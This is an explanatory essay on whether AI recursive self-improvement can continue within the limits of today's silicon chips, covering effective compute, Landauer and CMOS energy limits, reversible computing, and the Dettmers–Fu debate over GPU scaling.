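# Can AI systems improve themselves recursively within the limits of today's computing hardware?

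## What recursive self-improvement and a substrate limit are

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make better ones still. AI companies already use their own models to write software, run experiments and tune the training of the next model. All of this work runs on digital silicon chips, which do arithmetic on numbers fetched from separate memory. That physical technology is the computational substrate of today's AI. A substrate limit is a ceiling set by the technology itself or by physics, rather than by software, data, money or time. The dispute is over whether such a limit will halt recursive self-improvement until someone invents a fundamentally better kind of computer, or whether AI systems can improve a great deal on the current kind.

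### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which later writers often omit when they quote him.

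Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some test of design ability builds a successor that scores 110, and the next machines in the series score 115 and 117.5, each gain being half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none reaches 120. Or suppose each machine is 10 per cent better than its parent and takes a year to build. Improvement then continues at a steady 10 per cent a year. For progress to speed up, the proportional gains have to grow or the time between them has to shrink, and the premise that machines can design machines doesn't guarantee either.

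Good also allowed for the hardware to change. He considered the objection that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and answered that it could improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment". He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be an artificial neural network with a vast number of parts working in parallel, but he declined to discuss transistors. He therefore left open how much of the explosion would come from better thinking and how much from better equipment.

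### What the name covers

People use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term as broadly as possible. It includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. The system may edit its own files or build a new system. Its abilities may explode, progress may only speed up by some multiple, or the gains may fizzle out.

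*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, instead require the system to improve the mechanism that produces the improvements. By their definition, an agent that gets better at its tasks every month through a fixed training recipe does not qualify, because skill at tasks does not guarantee skill at improving. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026), who is sceptical of the whole idea, asks what the "self" is.

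Ord's broad sense is the best fit for a question about hardware. It makes the loop a matter of degree, so one can ask how strong it is and what weakens it, without waiting for a day on which humans have dropped out entirely. But it implies almost nothing about speed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a loose enough definition fits almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. They mostly set the term aside and define several narrower ones:

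- R&D automatability: AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. Humans might still do the work, because firms adopt slowly or regulators forbid the change.
- Self-sustaining acceleration: AI systems are enough to make progress in AI speed up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training computing.
- Intelligence explosion: AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

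Most other writers use the last term more loosely, to mean a period in which AI-driven improvement makes progress far faster than before. This looser sense is more useful. Ord calls the infinite version "singular growth" and is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen.

These conditions do not always occur together. AI could do all the research and progress could still slow down if each new idea takes more work to find than the last, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues say Good overlooked. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds human labour fixed but does not require it to be zero, so partial automation could in principle be enough. An explosion in the loose sense does not need self-sustaining acceleration. Ord's example is a constant tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year even if the shape of the curve never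 changed.

### From chips to effective compute

An AI chip is a piece of silicon with billions of tiny switches that do arithmetic, many steps at once. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step. A model is a very large collection of numbers, and a training run is the long calculation that adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, typically on thousands of chips for weeks or months. An experiment is usually a smaller calculation of the same sort, in which researchers test an idea for a better training method before using it in a full training run. Inference is running a finished model, whether to answer users or to do research.

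Training, experiments and inference all draw on the same supply of chips. A company that runs more AI systems as researchers has fewer chips left to test their ideas. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that human researchers' labour is likewise only one of the things a discovery needs.

How good a model turns out depends on both chips and algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training computing needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the same result takes half the computing. One measure they offer is the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

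Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. For example, a company trains a model on 1,000 chips, then buys 3,000 more while its researchers find methods that get the same result with a third of the computing. If the next training run lasts as long as the last, it will have twelve times the effective compute (four times the chips, three times the efficiency), equivalent to using 12,000 chips with the old methods. Without the new chips, effective compute would still have tripled, and a second discovery of the same size would have made it nine times the original.

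Because of that multiplication, a fixed stock of chips does not by itself stop the loop. Efficiency gains in inference matter as well as gains in training. When a model needs half the arithmetic to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, and if the copies do research, the research workforce doubles without any new chips. Ord says the models that economists build on this relation describe an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, because what grows in them is the amount of AI work, not how clever any one system is.

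### Three routes to more of it

AI systems can raise effective compute by writing better software, designing better chips, or making more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, treats each route as a feedback loop with its own delay.

| Route | What improves | Main delay before the gain feeds back |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | Training algorithms, training data, methods for getting more out of a finished model | About three months to train a new leading model; less for fine-tuning |
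| Better chips | The arithmetic that each chip delivers, from the same number of factories | Months to bring a new technology into the factories, many more to print a stock of chips |
| More chips | The number of factories and of the chips they turn out | Years to build a factory |

Forethought expects AI to take over the work in that order. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own workflows and train models on them. Chip engineering depends on craft knowledge that specialists at other firms pass from master to apprentice, and its experiments are physical. Making the chips would also require capable robots.

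"Today's computing hardware" can mean the chips that already exist, or it can mean chips of today's kind, no matter how many are built or how much the design is refined. In the first sense, only software can improve, and an intelligence explosion within that limit is called a software intelligence explosion. Much of the disagreement about hardware limits comes from people using the phrase in different senses.

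### Which ceiling

Everyone expects improvement to level off somewhere. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could be responsible.

- Limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose at an unbalanced game, and might face systems too chaotic to predict.
- Limits of intelligence per unit of resource. With the best possible algorithms and hardware, the solar system still has only one star to draw on.
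- Limits of the hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- Limits of the algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may fall far short of the most intelligent system that could run on the same computing.
- Limits of training data. Much knowledge never reaches a form that a model can learn from, especially knowledge that people do not put into words.
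- Earlier limits. The climb may stall before any of these because of some weakness in the AI that starts it.

The hardware paradigm is the substrate limit in the most literal sense. The resource ceiling is also physical, but it would apply even to the best computer that physics permits, so inventing a better computer would not remove it. A new kind of computer would not directly remove the other limits either.

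This matters because a stall would look much the same from outside whatever its cause, with scores no longer rising. Anthropic's essay describes two ways this could happen. In one, more computing and data cannot produce the judgement of a great researcher, and progress waits for a design to replace the Transformer, the neural-network architecture behind all current leading models. In the other, the world cannot make chips or supply electricity fast enough. The first is a limit of the algorithmic paradigm, while the second is a shortage that more factories and power stations of the existing kind would relieve. Neither would show that silicon had reached its limit, and Anthropic considers both unlikely.

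Salvaggio's main worry is about data and feedback. Recent gains are concentrated in tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer automatically, and he sees no reason to infer progress in the other abilities that self-improvement needs. Ord partly agrees, writing that even with unlimited effective compute, it is unclear that current architectures and training would succeed at tasks where there is no clean way to rate the output. If they are right, faster chips of any kind would not solve the hardest part of the problem.

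A breakthrough beyond the substrate would have to change how the computing happens. Reversible computing is the standard example. An ordinary chip constantly erases information, and each erasure must use a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. A reversible circuit avoids erasing information, so this limit does not apply to it. Optical computing, which uses light in place of electric current for some or all of the work, would also count, as would machines that do arithmetic inside the memory itself. Finer transistors, faster memory beside the processor, or a layout tailored to neural networks would not count, even if an AI system designed them and they made the chip ten times faster. The boundary is unclear in places, and improvements from "better chips" fall on both sides of it. Forethought estimates that chips could improve by a factor of roughly 100 within the current paradigm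 and roughly a million as the technology nears Landauer's limit.

### Three questions in one

Whether AI can improve itself recursively within the limits of today's hardware is three separate questions, and an argument that settles one often does not settle the others.

In Ord's broad sense, the loop already runs on existing chips. His examples include AI that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. By late 2026, the effect was large enough for outsiders to look for it in a company's overall progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the pace of improvement at Anthropic was about twice its earlier rate and tentatively credited AI with most of the current speed-up.

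The loop can accelerate on those chips if each gain brings the next one sooner while the stock of chips and the human staff stay the same. A doubling of speed isn't enough to establish this, since it could be the start of continued acceleration or a one-time gain.

A self-improvement loop could go very far before chips stop it without ever accelerating, or it could accelerate sharply and stop soon after. Forethought describes a plausible case of each. In its bumpy scenario, software alone sets off a rapid explosion that slows after about a thousandfold improvement, and further progress has to wait for chips. In its gradual scenario, software and chip design together are too weak to accelerate progress. It speeds up only once AI and robots also build the factories, starting at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becoming extremely fast.

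## How far chips are from the physical limits on energy

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the number of operations they can do per joule (the energy a one-watt device uses in a second) limits how much computing a given power supply can support. Current chips use far more energy than the physical minimum for ordinary computing, but the type of transistor they use will probably stop improving long before it reaches that minimum.

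### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer traced the minimum to erasing information. When a circuit resets a memory cell to 0, the cell ends up in the same state whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. The laws that govern the cell's particles never merge two states into one, so the lost distinction has to pass into the surroundings, as heat. The least possible heat is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, and ln 2 (about 0.69) reflects the two states that became one. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a paper on chips for robots, gives the value at 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, as 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

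An ordinary AND gate erases information because it takes in two bits and puts out one. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use this to estimate a ceiling on the energy efficiency of chips. One joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits. They allow a little more for intermediate steps and round to 10, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They put current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is below the ceiling by a factor of three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

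Their figure for current chips still holds. NVIDIA, which makes many of the chips that train leading models, specifies 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt data centre. Together they do up to 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for the whole site. The figure is 1.4 × 10¹³ with 4-bit numbers and 1.6 × 10¹² with 16-bit numbers. Real programs get less because they keep the arithmetic circuits busy only part of the time. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a utilisation of 45 to 55 per cent.

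Ten erasures per operation is much more doubtful. Only 8 bits are lost between the inputs and the output, but a multiplier consists of many small gates, and each one overwrites its old output. A simple 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates in addition to its adders, so a hundred erasures or more is more likely for a circuit built from ordinary gates.

| What changes | Ceiling (FLOP per joule) | Today (FLOP per joule) | Orders of magnitude left |
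|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the original sum | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹³ | 6.5 |
| Today's figure is a Rubin site at full speed | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 7 × 10¹² | 6.6 |
| Today's figure is a Rubin site at half utilisation | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10¹² | 6.9 |
| 100 erasures per operation | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹³ | 5.5 |
| 1,000 erasures per operation | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ | 4.5 |
| 1,000 erasures, each costing 100 kT | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ | 2.4 |

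The last row allows for reliability. Constantin explains in *The Transistor Cliff* that a transistor will turn on and off by itself if its switching energy is close to that of random thermal motion. Frank, in *Reversible Computing*, therefore estimates that ordinary erasure takes about 100 kT in practice, more than a hundred times Landauer's minimum. With that allowance and a thousand erasures, a gap of three million shrinks to about 240.

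*Photons = Tokens* puts the energy use of current AI hardware at 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the thermodynamic minimum. This differs so much from all these rows because it measures the energy to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) and counts the roughly 10¹² operations a model performs for each token as part of the excess. A better chip could only reduce the energy each operation uses, though better software could remove some of the operations.

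### The nearer limit of today's transistors

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS, a technology that builds logic gates from complementary pairs of transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it could become. Two of them worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and the third at both Epoch and MIT. They added up two costs for each 4-bit operation, switching the transistors and charging the wires between them:

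energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the charge a wire stores per volt. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range, from the most optimistic value they found credible to one close to current forecasts.

| Quantity | Range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | About 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, for reliability |
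| Switches per operation, each charging one wire | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier with a tenth of its transistors active, up to a full circuit with control logic |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre | About 2 at present, with no real change since 2007 |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About five times the spacing between transistors |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 at present |

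They left out leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off, after calculating that it would be negligible unless the voltage was very low. With every quantity at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, so neither can be ignored.

Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges. The results centred on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Multiplying numbers four times as long takes roughly sixteen times the energy, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip in 2023, performed 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so the estimate left room for a 207-fold improvement. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way, so any improvement from 40-fold to 1,000-fold is quite possible.

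This ceiling is about 6,400 times lower than the one from Landauer's principle. A reliable switch uses about 60 times Landauer's minimum energy, taking the middle of the estimated range, and an operation needs about 300 switches instead of 10 erasures. Most of the remaining factor of 3.5 comes from the wires. The comparison is rough because the two calculations use numbers of different lengths, but it shows that CMOS falls short of Landauer's limit for identifiable engineering reasons. The estimate excludes light-based and analogue computing, arithmetic inside memory, reversible circuits and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, so it is close to a substrate limit in the strict sense.

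Voltage matters most, because the energy used in the wires depends on its square. Cutting it from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would reduce that energy by a factor of 49, while cutting it to 0.5 volts would reduce it only by a factor of about two. Ho and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts but consider it unrealistic for a practical chip. Other analyses they cite find that leakage makes anything below about 0.2 volts wasteful, or that real chips need at least 0.5 volts.

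Industry forecasts are at the pessimistic end. Ho and colleagues used a roadmap that forecasts 0.6 volts, transistors 38 nanometres apart in 2037, and no fall in wire capacitance for 15 years. With those values and the middle figure of 300 wires, the ceiling is about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule, only 17 times what a Rubin site achieves.

Later roadmaps don't change this picture much. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, the Belgian research centre imec expects the spacing between transistor gates to fall from about 48 nanometres to 42 around 2030, stay there until the mid-2030s, and reach 39 in 2038. Chips would still become about three times as dense, mainly because manufacturers would stack transistors on top of each other. IBM announced a stacked design in June 2026. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports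 that it is up to 70 per cent more energy efficient than IBM's 2021 technology, and IBM thinks it could reach the market within five years.

Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, report that public roadmaps project the efficiency of logic gates will only double over the next dozen years. They attribute this to thermodynamics, because a switch of any size needs a minimum energy difference between on and off to be reliable. Both work at Vaire Computing, a start-up that develops reversible chips, so they have a commercial reason to argue that ordinary chips cannot improve much further, but the physics is much older than the company. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2022), a US government laboratory, estimate about 40 kT for the smallest usable transistor gate and about 500 times that once the rest of a fast circuit is included, for a practical minimum of 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules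 per bit. At 300 switches per operation, a chip at this minimum would be only three times as efficient as Rubin.

That factor of 500 is for fast general-purpose logic. The arithmetic circuits in an AI chip are more regular, so a limit of three is probably too low. But 200 looks optimistic for the next ten or fifteen years. Reaching it would require lower voltages and shorter wires than anything on the roadmaps, or much leaner circuits around the arithmetic.

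So far, whole chips have improved faster than their gates. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency has doubled every two years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years. Slides from IEEE SusTech (2024) describe a US government target of a 1,000-fold gain over two decades. Part of the past gain came from using numbers with fewer bits. Rubin does nearly nine times as many operations per joule with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The 200-fold estimate already assumes 4-bit numbers, so much of the remaining gain would have to come from other sources, including using less energy to move data.

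The limit is also on efficiency, and electricity is currently a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If efficiency had stopped improving then, cheaper manufacturing could still have made the same computing up to eleven times cheaper. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the CMOS estimate to cap how much computing a dollar can ever buy, but according to its documentation, other bottlenecks may take effect first.

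### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer avoids Landauer's limit by never discarding the information needed to run a step backwards. A reversible version of the AND gate keeps its two inputs and writes the answer to a third, blank bit. After copying the final result, the machine runs the calculation in reverse, which returns its working bits to blank without erasing them. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, reversible computers have no known fundamental limit on energy efficiency.

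The circuit also has to recover the energy physically. An ordinary gate stores charge to represent a 1 and then loses that energy as heat. A reversible chip raises and lowers its voltages gradually, so that the charge flows back to a resonator (a circuit that passes energy back and forth) and the next step can use it again. This works only if the logic is reversible too. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for such circuits, says that when one of these gates erases a bit, it loses all the energy of the stored charge, not just kT ln 2. The tool also has to weigh the energy saved against the spare bits, leftover outputs and backward pass that reversible logic adds.

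Chips waste less energy when they run more slowly. FirstPrinciples quotes Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, as saying that halving the clock speed cuts a chip's power use to a quarter. Two such chips would do the work of one full-speed chip for half the electricity. By the same scaling, a hundredfold saving would take a hundred times as many chips. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that AI suits this approach because developers already split its calculations across many processors. At 2023 prices, though, a second H100-class chip would have cost $30,000 and saved $1,500 of electricity. Reversible computing therefore makes sense when power is scarce or chips are very cheap.

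Reversible-computing hardware is at an early stage. Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for Vaire's adder circuit, which fits that saving (1 divided by 1.41 is 0.71). Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*) that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that the second chip would aim for competitive performance. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still describes the company's silicon as proof of concept. The superconducting design in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) is far more efficient, recycling 29/30 of its energy on each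 clock cycle, but that figure comes from circuit analysis, not a working processor.

Extreme cold can also lower the energy of a switch, because Landauer's minimum is proportional to temperature. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that switches with an estimated five times the minimum energy at -269°C, where the minimum is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. However, even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to pump each joule of heat up to room temperature, which cancels the advantage. Frank therefore calculates the total energy needed using the temperature of wherever the heat ends up, such as the Earth's atmosphere.

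### Yampolskiy's argument from the limits of computation

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used physical limits to argue against recursive self-improvement itself. He argued that all software needs hardware to store, move and process information, and that physics limits all three on any hardware, including future kinds. He also argued that more complex systems need more matter, so the matter available sets an upper bound on intelligence.

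For the physical limits, he points to researchers such as Hans Bremermann and Seth Lloyd. Bremermann derived a speed limit by dividing the energy in a piece of matter (mc²) by Planck's constant, which gives about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram. Lloyd's calculation gives a similar number of operations per second. A Rubin chip does fewer than 10¹⁷ per second. The limits on how much information can fit into a given space with a given energy are similarly remote. Heat would stop an ordinary computer long before it reached these limits. A kilogram of matter erasing bits at Bremermann's rate, at room temperature, would give off about a thousand times as much power as the Sun.

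Yampolskiy grants that we are "obviously far away" from running out of matter for supercomputers. His argument has force mainly because he defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as open-ended improvement whose gains grow over time. Any limit rules out a process that must go on forever, but AI could still help make better AI until it reached that limit. The argument holds whether chips can improve threefold or a million-fold, so we can't use it to estimate how much they can improve or how many years that would take.

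Most computer scientists believe that certain hard problems have no fast exact solution. Yampolskiy argues that, if so, more intelligence will not provide one, and better answers will have to come from more hardware. That may well be true of the hardest cases, but AI research mostly looks for methods that work well enough, and a better approximation is still an improvement. He also argues that a program able to write a more capable successor must already have had the successor's abilities, because writing it counts as part of solving the problem. This argument ignores efficiency, even though his own first example of an improvement is software that solves the same problems faster or with less memory. A program that needs half the computing for the same answers doubles effective compute without solving anything new.

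## The argument that chips and transformers have almost stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient deep learning at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that GPUs, the type of chip that most AI runs on, have already stopped improving in any way that matters. His case against self-improvement has five steps:

1. Arithmetic gets cheaper as transistors shrink, but moving data to the arithmetic units does not keep pace.
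2. GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers), high-bandwidth memory, a unit that copies data in bulk, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers.
3. The transformer is close to the best design that physics allows.
4. Linear progress needs exponentially growing resources, and better GPUs no longer supply them.
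5. A superintelligence would therefore fill gaps in what AI can do, without extending the frontier, and could not set off a runaway process.

Dettmers defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do everything humans do, including physical work. A model that could do all of AI research but couldn't sew a sleeve onto a T-shirt would not count, but it could still run the software loop. The claim in his title could therefore be true without ruling out self-improvement. The five steps in the argument are more directly relevant to the loop, and some have much better support than others.

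### Why the arithmetic units wait

Dettmers starts with caches, the small memories on a chip. Large caches use the same technology as small ones but are slower, because signals have further to travel. By his account, the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, so designers give most of a chip's area to memory. He writes that a chip that does 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations per second) would be easy to build, but that no memory could keep it supplied with data. The imbalance between arithmetic and memory is real, but he exaggerates how easy the arithmetic would be. At the 4-bit efficiency of a whole Rubin site, 10¹⁹ operations per second would take about 700 kilowatts.

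To write one token, a chip running a model with 100 billion active weights (the trained numbers the model uses for each token) must fetch all of them from memory and use each in one multiplication and one addition. If each weight is stored as an 8-bit number, or one byte, a Rubin chip reading 22 terabytes per second from its memory takes 4.5 milliseconds to fetch them. The chip does 1.75 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic takes 0.011 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore busy about one four-hundredth of the time. Keeping them fully busy would require about 800 operations per byte fetched, but generating one reply at a time requires only two.

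The remedy is to generate many replies at once, so that each fetched weight is used for all of them. The same division, using NVIDIA's specifications for three generations of its chips, gives the number of replies needed.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Bytes read per second | Operations needed per byte | Replies needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹² | 310 | 150 |
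| H100 (2022) | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.35 × 10¹² | 590 | 300 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 800 | 400 |

The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has widened, but less than people often suggest. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, reports that from the A100 to Rubin, arithmetic speed grew at least 56-fold and memory bandwidth 11-fold, so the ratio between them grew about fivefold. But the 56-fold figure seems to compare 8-bit arithmetic on the A100 with 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin. A byte holds twice as many 4-bit weights as 8-bit weights, so if bandwidth is counted in weights rather than bytes, the ratio grew about half as much.

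Batching has limits too. The chip also has to read a cache of earlier text for each conversation, which other conversations can't share. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. If each token uses one expert in 32, a batch of 400 gives each expert only about 12 tokens, and the chip again spends most of its time waiting for weights to be read. Larger batches can also slow down each reply. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between cost per token and speed, including the constraints of network bandwidth and latency.

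Software can get around part of the problem. In speculative decoding, a fast method guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass, so each fetch of the weights serves several tokens of the same reply. Finn (2026) explains in *The economics of speculative decoding* that for a model without experts, even wrong guesses add no time if the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Mixtures of experts and compressed caches use up some of that idle capacity.

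Dettmers is right about data movement, at least for generating text. It limits training much less, because training processes enormous batches. The bottleneck also depends on how chips are designed, not on silicon itself. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* notes that Groq builds memory directly onto its chips and moves 150 terabytes per second, about 15 times as much as NVIDIA's B200. On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so a large model needs many of these chips, but they are ordinary digital chips.

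### What a dollar of chip has bought since 2018

The claim that GPUs peaked around 2018 is easier to check. Epoch AI compares NVIDIA's GB300, a 2025 chip, with its P100 from 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the width of its numbers therefore scores no higher, which rules out three of the six features on Dettmers's list. Of the other three, high-bandwidth memory was already in the P100, and tensor cores arrived in 2017 with the V100, which did about six times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the P100. Even if the V100 had cost no more than the P100, performance per dollar would still have risen about sixfold since the V100, and only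 the unit for bulk copying is left on the list to explain that gain. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* also finds growth of 36 per cent a year with 16-bit numbers throughout, before counting narrower formats and tensor cores. Rahman attributes this growth to more transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI.

Progress has been uneven, which may explain why a careful observer thought it had ended. From 2023 to mid-2024, average performance per dollar spent grew by only 6 per cent a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Growth averaged 49 per cent a year over the three years to the end of 2025.

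These are peak arithmetic rates, and Dettmers could fairly reply that arithmetic isn't the bottleneck. His case is stronger for memory bandwidth. The P100 could read 0.73 terabytes per second and the GB300 reads 8, an 11-fold increase for 5.5 times the price, so bandwidth per dollar only doubled in nine years, or grew about 8 per cent a year. Number formats with fewer bits also fit more numbers into each byte, but that gain does run out. Rubin reads nearly three times as much per second as the GB300, so bandwidth per dollar should jump in 2026 unless the price has nearly tripled as well.

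So GPUs did not peak in 2018, although the part of them that limits text generation improved less than the headline figures. Dettmers is also right that smaller number formats have little left to offer. According to NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers made training 1.9 times faster and tripled peak inference throughput, with accuracy on most tests within about one per cent. Designers can halve the width only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1. Dettmers expects any further change to trade memory against computing speed.

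### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who works on the same kind of software at the University of California, San Diego, and the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and inference often uses less than 10 per cent. Better software, designed together with the hardware, could therefore yield roughly another tenfold gain. Together AI sells AI computing, so it has an interest in this being true.

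Going from 20 per cent to full utilisation would be a one-time fivefold gain. Training with 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers would double the peak, and together these give Fu's order of magnitude. But no real program keeps every arithmetic unit busy. With 50 per cent utilisation, about what *Photons = Tokens* assumes, and the 1.9-fold speed-up that NVIDIA measured, the gain is a little under fivefold. This is useful, but it would run out in about 18 months if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, and a loop that relied on utilisation alone would then stop.

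For inference, going from 5 per cent utilisation to full use would be a 20-fold gain, but the low utilisation is largely a result of the memory bottleneck. A Rubin chip that writes 32 replies at once can use at most 8 per cent of its arithmetic units, however good the software is. When Dettmers and Fu debated in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers based his argument on memory movement and Fu based his on unused capacity, but they were largely describing the same idle circuits. They disagree about how much of that idle capacity software can put to use. Larger batches and speculative decoding can put some of it to use.

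doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which the company set its AI system, Maxwell, to speed up a DeepSeek model on B200 chips. Maxwell's version reached three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, and beat every comparable published result on the newer GB300. This fits Fu's view that software leaves a lot of performance unused, and it is also a small example of the loop, because an AI system did the work. It is limited evidence against Dettmers, who had already written that vLLM and similar programs were inefficient for smaller installations and that software could fix this. He thinks the leading companies' private systems are already close to the optimum, and a comparison with vLLM doesn't test that.

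Fu also argues that the models of late 2025 could not show what the newest chips would do, because developers had trained them mostly on older ones. Epoch AI's sales data support him. Blackwell chips' share of buyers' spending rose from nothing in the third quarter of 2024 to about 79 per cent by the last quarter of 2025. Dettmers had suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might signal a plateau, but that model came too early to settle the matter. Here too, newer chips would only delay a plateau, and the argument holds only while new generations keep coming.

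### The dated forecasts

Dettmers wrote in December 2025 that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", because further improvement would become physically infeasible. He also expected gains from rack-level design to run out in 2026 or 2027. A rack is a cabinet of chips wired to work as one machine.

A year later, scaling continues. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than in 2023. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two-year version of the forecast runs until December 2027, so it could still come true, but the chip data show no sign of a stop.

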